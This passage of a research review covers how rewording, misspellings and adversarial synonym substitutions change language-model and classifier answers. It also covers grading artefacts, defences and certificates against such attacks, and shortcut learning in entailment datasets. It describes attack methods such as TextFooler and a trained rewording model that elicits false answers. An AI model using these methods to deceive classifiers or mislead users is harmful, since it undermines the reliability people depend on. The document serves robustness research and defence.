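Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording, it answered nearly a quarter incorrectly in at least one other wording. On SimpleQA, the share was about a third. Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to any wording as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, since guessing a fact by chance is unlikely. They suggest that different wordings trigger different associations inside the network, but didn't test this.

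The gap warrants some caution, partly because GPT-4.1's 58.5% depends on the number of wordings tested. Being right on all of them becomes harder with each one added. Some rewordings may also be faulty. The annotators' answers suggest that 2% of the TruthfulQA rewordings change the question. With eight rewordings per question, about 15% of the questions would then have at least one faulty rewording. A faulty rewording doesn't necessarily change the grade, but such rewordings could account for part of the gap. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as a second model checking that the rewordings were equivalent. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's usual grade differed from its grade on the original wording fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For Qwen-3 0.6B, it stayed at about 18%. Faulty rewordings therefore seem to explain some of GPT-4.1's inconsistency on GSM8K, but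 little of the weaker Qwen model's.

The study also has no control in which models answer the same wording twice, and it includes no model released in 2026. *Brittlebench* (2026) provides some evidence on newer systems. It found that altered prompts reduced accuracy about as much in commercial frontier models as in models with openly available parameters, and that typing errors and changed spacing lowered even the largest models' scores by several points. It also raises the possibility that paraphrases written by a language model make questions easier because they standardise the language. If so, real users' wordings could cause more errors than the tests suggest.

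How much accuracy falls depends on the kind of change. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing the vocabulary of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. Misspellings can lower accuracy more. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 90% of 100 GSM8K mathematics problems, but 70% after a program had swapped letters in the text. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), cited by Faghih and colleagues, found that adding an irrelevant clause to a mathematics problem can also greatly change a model's performance.

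Deliberate search still finds more failures than ordinary rewording, as it did with BERT. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to produce rewordings that keep the original meaning but elicit false answers. Its developers trained it against a single small model, but its rewordings also worked against larger models and on datasets not used in training. The larger models made fewer errors on any single rewording but still failed on the worst ones. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) extends paraphrase tests to agents.

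### How much of the effect comes from grading

A model may give the right answer under every wording and still lose marks because a grading program doesn't recognise it. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that such grading errors explain much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and answer format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They graded the answers in two ways.

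Traditional grading of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options and ignores what the model would have written. For open questions, a program extracts the answer and matches it against a key. Another method gives a language model the question, the key and the full reply, and has it judge whether the reply is correct. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under traditional grading ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the traditional program could already recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little between templates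 under either method.

This is strong evidence against some of the figures in older studies, in which a change of format moved accuracy by tens of points. But it doesn't refute the findings of Faghih and colleagues, because Hua and colleagues changed only the templates, not the questions, and measured stability mainly through average accuracy, which can stay constant while individual answers switch. There was such switching in their human check, in which people graded the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the least stable benchmark. Even Gemma-2, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of half a point, was right under some templates and wrong under others on 14% of that benchmark's questions.

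Rigid matching can't explain much of what Faghih and colleagues found either. Their models answered in free text, and a grade on the factual questions counted only if at least three of four judging models agreed on it. For mathematics, their program treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. But a judging model may itself be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this point about Hua and colleagues' proposal, and argues that researchers should measure a judge's sensitivity before relying on it. Faghih and colleagues gave their judges the same instructions for every paraphrase, which rules out differences caused by the instructions. A judge could still grade two equivalent replies differently because one is phrased more clearly. People grading a sample of the switched answers would show how often that happens.

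## Methods for making models withstand changed wording

Developers can help a network withstand changed wording by training it on altered texts, or by cleaning and screening texts before they reach the network. A more ambitious aim is a certificate, a proof that no change from a defined set can alter the output for a given text. Researchers obtain certificates from either interval bounds or randomised smoothing. Almost all of this work concerns classifiers and attackers who replace individual words with synonyms.

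Research on these methods often reports two measures. Attacked accuracy is the share of test texts that a network still classifies correctly after an attack program has tried to fool it by changing the wording. Certified accuracy is the share that the network provably classifies correctly in every allowed version of the text. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because a better attack might fool the network more often and a better proof might cover more texts. Nobody can measure it by trying every version, because there are too many. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight substitutes per word, and the median film review in the IMDB dataset still had 10<sup>31</sup> versions.

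### Training on altered texts

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each text as written. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each text:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*x*′ ∈ *S*(*x*)</sub> *L*(*θ*; *x*′, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *L* for the loss, *S*(*x*) for the set of allowed versions of the text *x*, and E for the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is a search for the version on which the network does worst. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on that version. Training takes more computing than usual, but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

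The search takes a lot of computation when it uses real words. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries for an average IMDB review, so one pass through the 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million classifications, and the search must be repeated as the network changes. Jia and colleagues judged this too slow, so they tried adding four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data. Accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 35% for a small convolutional network (CNN), a type that reads a few neighbouring words at a time. Even 64 copies per review did not produce high robustness, because random copies are unlikely to include the most damaging combination of words.

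Shifting the word vectors is much faster than replacing words, because the training program can calculate which change to each number in a vector would raise the loss, and then move the vectors a short way in that direction. The inner maximum then covers all shifts up to some size, so no list of synonyms is needed. *FreeLB* (2019) takes several such steps per text and trains on a variety of shifted versions, using no more computation than the standard multi-step method.

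The protection is modest, perhaps partly because a shifted vector usually matches no word, and a real synonym may lie further away than the permitted shift. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 29.0% on IMDB. A later version, FreeLB++, reached 45.3%. FreeLB's developers mainly wanted to improve accuracy on unaltered text, and on unaltered reviews it rose slightly, from 92.1% to 93.0%.

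Other methods train on actual synonyms. One of them, ATFL, speeds up the attack so that it can run during training. It raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, from 0.6% to 63.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 85.0%. ASCC trains on the whole region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms, and kept 74.0% accuracy under the same attack. With BERT, however, ASCC kept only 19.4% under TextFooler, less than FreeLB, so a method's success with one network and attack is weak evidence that it will work with others.

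### Cleaning the input and detecting attacks

A spelling corrector undoes typing errors before the text reaches the network, but it can't help against synonyms. Synonym encoding replaces each word with a code that it shares with its synonyms, so an attacker who swaps "film" for "movie" changes nothing in the network's input. But synonyms form chains. Jia and colleagues calculated that if every word shared a code with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words would have the same code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A practical encoder has to cut these chains, and wherever it cuts one, an attacker can still swap two similar words that have different codes. Bouri and Saoud tested one encoder, SEM, with a CNN, which reached 87.6% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 62.2% under the PWWS attack. SEM needs little computing because it only looks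 words up.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for signs of substitution instead. They use ELECTRA, a language network whose developers trained it to tell original words from replacements that another network had inserted. Their program works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates for each token the probability that somebody has replaced it.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
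3. The classifier processes both the text as received and the masked text.
4. If its confidence in the first label differs between the two by more than about 30 percentage points, the program flags the text.

The method relies on attacks being fragile. An attack program typically stops as soon as the label changes, so masking a few of its substitutes has a large effect. Masking the oddest words in an unaltered text has less effect, because they are often names, which matter less to the label. One news item reported that the police had warned about phishing after somebody targeted their "fraud squad chief". An attack changed the phrase to "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the classifier's label from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). Masking the suspicious tokens restored the science and technology label, at 96%.

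At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of unaltered texts, the program caught 98.5% of TextFooler's altered IMDB reviews. It also caught 96.3% of those from the stricter attack by Morris and colleagues, which uses better synonyms. But when attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. If one text in a hundred is altered, 10,000 texts will produce about 98 correct alarms and 990 false ones. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the program will then miss more attacks.

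Screening 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds with the detector, against 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone. Zhu and colleagues call this fourfold increase marginal, and 14 milliseconds per item will bother few users. The detector needs a version of ELECTRA for the language of the text. The tests also did not include attacks designed to evade the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could use it to find substitutes that it classifies as original words.

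### Certificates from interval bounds

The method of Jia and colleagues covers all versions of a text in a single calculation. It starts from the vectors of a word and its allowed substitutes. For each position *j* in the vector, the program records the lowest and highest value among these words:

ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> = min<sub>*w*</sub> *φ*(*w*)<sub>*j*</sub>, *u*<sub>*j*</sub> = max<sub>*w*</sub> *φ*(*w*)<sub>*j*</sub>

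where *φ*(*w*) is the vector of word *w*. The limits form a box that contains every allowed word. The program then carries them through the network layer by layer. Most layers compute weighted sums. The highest possible sum takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and the lowest possible sum does the reverse. At the end there is an interval for the score of each label. If the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the answer.

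The intervals always contain every possible value, but they can be far wider than necessary. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 1) and its only synonym has (1, 0). The two numbers add up to 1 for either word, but the program has recorded only that each number lies between 0 and 1, so it puts the sum between 0 and 2. The box formed by these intervals includes points such as (1, 1) that belong to neither word.

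Each further layer's intervals are computed from these exaggerated ones. If every layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, the recorded intervals double in width at each layer. After ten layers they are 1,024 wide, while the true outputs for the two words differ by only 32. With intervals this wide, the possible scores of different labels overlap and the program can prove nothing. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable certificate for BERT, whose standard version has twelve layers.

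For small networks, suitable training keeps the intervals narrow. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the intervals allow. They started with very small boxes and gradually enlarged them. They also let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors so that synonyms would fit into tighter boxes. Without this transformation, they could certify no more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

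The full method gave a CNN a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB. A genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate texts, reduced the CNN's accuracy to 75.0%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures. The same calculation certified 0.1% of reviews for an ordinarily trained CNN.

Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long as ordinary training. The robust network scored only 86% on the reviews it was trained on, less than the ordinary network scored on new ones, and making it larger did not help. Checking was much faster with certificates than with the genetic attack, taking five seconds rather than over three hours for the same 1,000 reviews.

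### Certificates from randomised smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents a method that uses only the network's outputs. A program makes many copies of a text, replaces words at random in each copy, has the network classify them all, and returns the most common label. The method therefore works with any classifier. As Goyal and colleagues also note, this includes networks that read characters or pieces of words, which interval bounds on whole-word vectors cannot handle.

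The proof uses two sets of words for each word in the text. The synonym set contains the substitutes an attacker may use. The pool, usually larger, contains the words from which the program draws at random when it makes its copies. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the program will draw from the pool of "movie" instead of the pool of "film". Suppose the two pools are the same size and share 90% of their words. Whichever word the text contains, a random draw then has a 90% chance of coming from the shared words, so the change can shift a label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points.

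With *R* changed words, each with a 90% overlap, the chance that every draw comes from the shared parts is 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>. The correct label can lose up to 1 − 0.9<sup>*R*</sup> of the votes, and its closest rival can gain as much. The program can therefore issue a certificate if

vote margin > 2(1 − 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>).

A margin of 0.7 between two labels means that the correct one has 85% of the votes. For four changed words the required margin is 0.688, so the text qualifies, and the correct label keeps at least 50.6% of the votes and still wins. For five words the required margin is 0.819, and the correct label could drop to 44%. In general, 0.9<sup>*R*</sup> is replaced by the product of the smallest overlaps that the attacker can produce.

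These figures are for an exact margin, but the program estimates the margin from a sample. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies and accepted a 1% risk of wrongly certifying a text. For two labels, this means subtracting about 0.046 from the measured margin. A measured margin of 0.7 therefore certifies a text against only three changed words, and certifying it against four would require a measured margin above 0.734.

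At 90% overlap, even a unanimous vote could certify only six changes, far too few for a film review in which an attacker may replace every word. The overlaps have to be closer to 100%, so Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms and collect up to 100 words per pool. If a chain has fewer than 100 words in total, all its words get the same pool, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote.

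Larger pools overlap more but preserve less of the text's meaning. With pools of up to 20 words, a CNN classified 88.5% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.6%. Pools of up to 100 words raised certified accuracy to 81.2% and barely reduced ordinary accuracy, to 88.1%. With pools of up to 1,000 words, ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%. Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT.

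The loss of ordinary accuracy can be greater in other tests. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% while it gained some robustness, and attributed the drop to pools that connect unrelated words. SAFER also needs extra computation every time it is used, because the vote itself is the classifier.

### Growth bounds and the comparison of methods

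Bouri and Saoud propose to limit how strongly a network reacts to any change in its input. For each output *i* and each input number *j*, they calculate a value *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> that the rate of change of *i* with respect to *j* can never exceed. If a substitution turns the input *x* into *x*′ and shifts the number *j* by *δ*<sub>*j*</sub>, then

|*F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*′) − *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)| ≤ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> |*δ*<sub>*j*</sub>|.

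Training adds the sum of all these values to the loss, so the network learns to be less sensitive. This method needs no search for adversarial examples. For a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, one training pass through IMDB took 25 seconds with this method and nearly five minutes with interval bounds.

The table gives results for CNNs on IMDB. The SAFER row comes from Ye and colleagues, who used their own synonym sets and reported certified accuracy. The other rows come from Bouri and Saoud and show accuracy under the PWWS attack.

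| Method | Unaltered reviews | Altered reviews | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7% | 0.6% | None |
| Adversarial training (ATFL) | 85.0% | 63.6% | Generating attacks during training |
| Synonym encoding (SEM) | 87.6% | 62.2% | Lost distinctions between similar words |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | Lower accuracy, slower training |
| Randomised smoothing (SAFER) | 88.1% | 81.2% (certified) | Thousands of classifications per text |
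| Growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | A separate derivation for each type of network |

Growth bounds do well here without reducing ordinary accuracy, but the reported results need careful reading. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, which is the accuracy under one attack, PSO, rather than the share of reviews for which robustness was proved. They also report 90.6% for BERT under TextFooler, on a sample of 500 reviews. They describe BERT as supplying word vectors to a smaller network. They derive the bounds only for smaller types of network, so the guarantee would not extend to BERT's own layers.

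The successor method has a similar problem. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) also limit curvature, meaning how quickly the rates of change vary. They reason that PSO searches for words that do more damage together than separately. They add a term for curvature to the right-hand side of the inequality and call the resulting guarantee tighter. But the 2025 inequality already holds without this term, so adding a positive amount can only loosen it. Penalising curvature during training may still produce a sturdier network.

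Bouri and colleagues' main result is 90.7% accuracy under the PSO attack for a CNN that sorts Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics, 23.4 points above the 2025 method. But the CNN classifies only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, and they attacked only questions it had got right. Its accuracy under attack across all questions would be about 57%. The 2025 method's 67.3% apparently refers to all questions, in which case the newer method does worse.

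Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, find the dominant direction in each text's token vectors and subtract it before the network chooses a label. They suspect that attackers exploit this direction. The method needs neither synonym lists nor attacks during training. They report better robustness on eight datasets, with similar accuracy on unaltered texts. Removing more than one direction, however, sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered texts.

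### Whether the methods reach large generative models

SAFER is the easiest method to apply to other models, because it needs only a model's outputs. A firm that uses a large language model to sort its letters could have the model classify altered copies of each letter, then take the most common answer. At 5,000 copies each, 1,000 letters a month would take five million calls. Using 100 copies would reduce that to 100,000 calls, but the correction for sampling error would grow from 0.046 to about 0.33. A measured margin of 0.7 would then be enough to certify only one changed word at 90% overlap.

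Written answers are harder to protect than classifications, because there is no fixed list of labels to vote on. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful guarantees for translation, and their failure with BERT makes success with much deeper networks unlikely. Bouri and Saoud exclude tasks that need a decision for each token, as a language model makes when it writes. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending their detector to hidden instructions and hallucinations, but have not yet done so. Adversarial training has no such formal obstacle, but it requires access to the parameters and a loss that penalises bad answers without penalising good ones that are phrased differently.

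### What a synonym certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate holds only for the substitutions on its list, and attackers can use other words. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, BERT with SAFER scored 9.5% under TextFooler, slightly below BERT with no defence, although Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% of their test reviews. The two results need not conflict, because TextFooler ran with its usual, looser definition of a synonym and so could use words outside SAFER's sets.

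The certificates of Jia and colleagues and of SAFER also don't cover inserted words, deleted words or a new sentence structure. Chatbot users make all of these changes when they rephrase a question, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Some later methods are meant to cover more kinds of changes. ARC certifies a network against small edits that a user defines as programs, but Bouri and Saoud report that it works well only for up to two substitutions. In their comparison, Text-CRS, a more general smoothing method from 2024, kept 84.4% accuracy under the TextFooler attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. This result is encouraging, but it again concerns a classifier under one attack.

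A longer list of permitted word changes is not always better, because some of the added pairs will differ in meaning. If the list treats "kid" and "girl" as synonyms, a network can be certified only if it gives the same answer for both words, even when the difference should change the answer.

A certificate proves only that a model's answer would stay the same under a given set of wording changes, not that the answer is correct. A classifier that called every review positive would qualify for a certificate on every text. Researchers can count the certified answers that are correct because their test texts are labeled, but the texts a model classifies in actual use have no labels.

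## Shortcuts in training data and failure on new kinds of text

The rewording tests measure how often a network changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Networks that rely on shortcuts have the opposite fault of giving the same answer even when the meaning changes.

Networks learn shortcuts because the training loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so training strengthens any pattern that raises this probability. If most of the horror films in a collection of reviews are bad, the word "horror" predicts a negative label, and training gives it weight just as it does "dull". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, treat a pattern as spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Replacing "horror" with "comedy" doesn't make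 a hostile review friendly, but replacing "dull" with "gripping" may. The training data show which words and labels occur together, but not how changing a word would affect the label.

A shortcut does no harm while new texts resemble the training data, but it fails when they differ from that data (distribution shift), for instance on a website whose users love horror films.

### Guessing the label from half of the input

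Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in textual entailment, also called natural language inference. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than chance.

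In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test examples, and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the examples in the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34% to 35% of examples.

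The workers' habits explain the result. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the contradiction says that she is not taking money for her sticks. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, to help provide for her family, and the entailed one replaces the details with "at least three people". Gururangan and colleagues call such traces annotation artefacts. They looked for them by comparing how often a word *w* occurs with a label *c* with how often it would do so by chance:

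PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)) ]

The words that most strongly indicated contradiction in SNLI included "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat". Sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicted the many captions about dogs. Length was another clue, because workers often wrote an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. Some of the workers' habits may come from their instructions, which included an example that changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors".

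Gururangan and colleagues then tested three networks that read both sentences. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others. The 72.7% is far above what guessing would score, so DIIN must have used the premise to some extent, but its overall score overstated its skill.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

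A network can also use a shortcut that involves both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, entailment is usually the right label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can label these correctly with another shortcut, by predicting contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation.

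McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test on which such rules must fail. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from thirty templates, and covers word overlap and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The table shows its scores on HANS.

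| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

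BERT was wrong every time on passive sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor. Three older networks did worse than BERT on the misleading word-overlap pairs, getting 2% or less of them right.

The sentences are not too hard for people. Linguists who had not seen HANS before got 97% right. Crowd workers got 76%, but they were about equally accurate whether the answer was entailment or not, so they probably weren't following the overlap rule. BERT seems to have learned the grammar it needed, since it did well at matching verbs to their subjects in an earlier study that McCoy and colleagues cite. They conclude that training on MultiNLI did too little to make BERT apply that grammar to entailment.

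### The same training with different results

Two networks with the same design and training data can take different shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small final layer that picks the label. Both were determined by the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. BERT's own parameters started from the same values in every run.

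| Test | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held-out examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs where word overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctor.") | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Added phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager.") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
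| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general account of this spread. Let *P* be the source of the training texts, and let the expected loss of a network *f* on new texts from that source be

*R*(*f*) = E<sub>(*x*, *y*) ~ *P*</sub> [ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) ].

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks whose *R* is nearly the same and close to the minimum. Training selects only for a low *R*, so incidental details such as the random seed determine which of these networks it returns.

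A held-out test set cannot reveal the difference, because its examples also come from *P* and it only estimates *R* again. For example, the MultiNLI training set has 392,702 examples, of which 261 contradict the overlap rule. If the 9,815 held-out examples have the same proportion, about six or seven of them contradict it. A network that gets all of these wrong scores less than 0.1 percentage points lower than one that gets them all right, while the best and worst of the 100 networks differ by 1.2 points.

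D'Amour and colleagues also varied the seed of BERT's pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI, and the rank correlation between the MultiNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07. Picking the network with the best MultiNLI score would therefore barely help to find one that handles word order well. For misspelt text, the correlation was 0.40 to 0.43.

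*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found two groups among the 100 networks of McCoy, Min and Linzen. One group makes some use of grammar, while the other treats a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. The groups lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space, and ordinary training is unlikely to cross between them because it moves in small steps that lower the loss.

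Some shortcuts improve a network's score on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks do predict cancer in the training images, so a network that ignored them would score lower. In an underspecified case, training fails to select a better network that would score equally well, so a developer could remove the shortcut without losing ordinary accuracy.

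### Adding examples that break the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on HANS, rounded to the nearest point, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they also tested it on templates left out of training. BERT learned from other sentence types that "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not establish that the artists saw them. But it also learned a new shortcut when all the passive sentences in the training data were labelled non-entailment. It then rejected every valid inference from a passive, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", although it had got all of these right before.

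Kaushik and colleagues had workers write the extra examples by revising film reviews, changing only what was needed to make the opposite label correct. Each original and its revision have opposite labels, so anything the worker left unchanged, such as the genre, appears once with each label and predicts neither. A small BiLSTM trained only on original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. Some of the gain on revised reviews may come from recognising how the workers edit, since training on revised reviews alone gave 89.1% on other revised reviews but only 62.5% on originals.

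BERT did better on the revised film reviews. On SNLI, however, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the premise. Training on original and revised pairs together recovered much of that loss. A classifier given only the hypotheses from the combined data did hardly better than guessing.

Workers in the pilot studies took about five minutes to revise each review, so revising all 25,000 reviews in the IMDB training set would take some 2,100 hours. A language model could write examples faster, but its text has patterns of its own. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on entailment data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that some of these patterns are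 common to several models.

Deleting the easy examples takes even less work, but it creates new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a clue to those labels.

### Changing what the loss rewards

Developers can also keep the data and change the training objective. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that can use only the shortcut, for example by reading only the hypothesis. The most direct way to use this shortcut model is to weight each of the main model's training examples by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability the shortcut model gives the correct label, so an example it solves with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05.

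Their own methods instead combine the two models during training. The simplest, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label:

*p̂*<sub>*c*</sub> ∝ *p*<sub>*c*</sub> · *b*<sub>*c*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*c*</sub> comes from the main network, *b*<sub>*c*</sub> from the shortcut model, and the products are rescaled to add up to one. The loss uses *p̂*, but only the main network's parameters change. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", the shortcut model gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each, and the main network is undecided at a third each. The combined probabilities are then 90%, 5% and 5%. Training pushes up the main network's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus its combined probability. If contradiction is correct, the push is 0.10, and if entailment is correct, it is 0.95. Without the shortcut model it would be 0.67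 in both cases. The main network therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. Afterwards the developer discards the shortcut model and uses the main network alone.

Clark and colleagues report gains of 9 points on a question-answering test with misleading sentences added, and 12 points on a test of questions about images, where the usual answers differ from those in training. In their experiments with artificial shortcuts, weighting the training examples did little when the shortcut model gave nearly every correct label a probability of about 50%, because all the weights were similar. Multiplying the two models' predictions could overcorrect, so that the main network avoided whatever label the shortcut pointed to. A refined version prevented this by having the network learn how much to rely on the shortcut model for each example, and methods of this kind generally worked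 best.

The method may reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that removing the shortcut model from training lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.20 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The greater limitation is that the developer must already know the shortcut to build a model of it.

The method of Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, requires similar knowledge, because the developer has to divide the training examples into groups. One group might be contradictions without a negation. Training then minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

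min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*) ∈ *g*</sub> [ *L*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) ]

This has no effect if the network is large enough to fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups, even though the network still makes errors on new texts from the neglected group. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent such a close fit by penalising large parameter values more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one entailment task and two image tasks, and average accuracy remained high.

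### Broader pretraining

Pretraining on many kinds of text before fine-tuning makes a network depend less on the peculiarities of one dataset, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared networks such as BERT with older types on seven datasets with realistic shifts between training and test text. The pretrained networks lost much less accuracy. More varied pretraining text could help further, but larger networks were not necessarily more robust.

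Pretraining does not improve robustness to every kind of shift. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than traditional models on noisy data. BERT also scored far below chance on the misleading pairs in HANS, despite its pretraining.

### Evidence on newer models

Most of these results are at least six years old and concern small networks fine-tuned for one task. BERT's HANS scores don't show how well a current chatbot would do, because the chatbot has many more parameters and far more varied training data. But the training objective still rewards any pattern that helps predict the next word, and researchers have found newer shortcuts.

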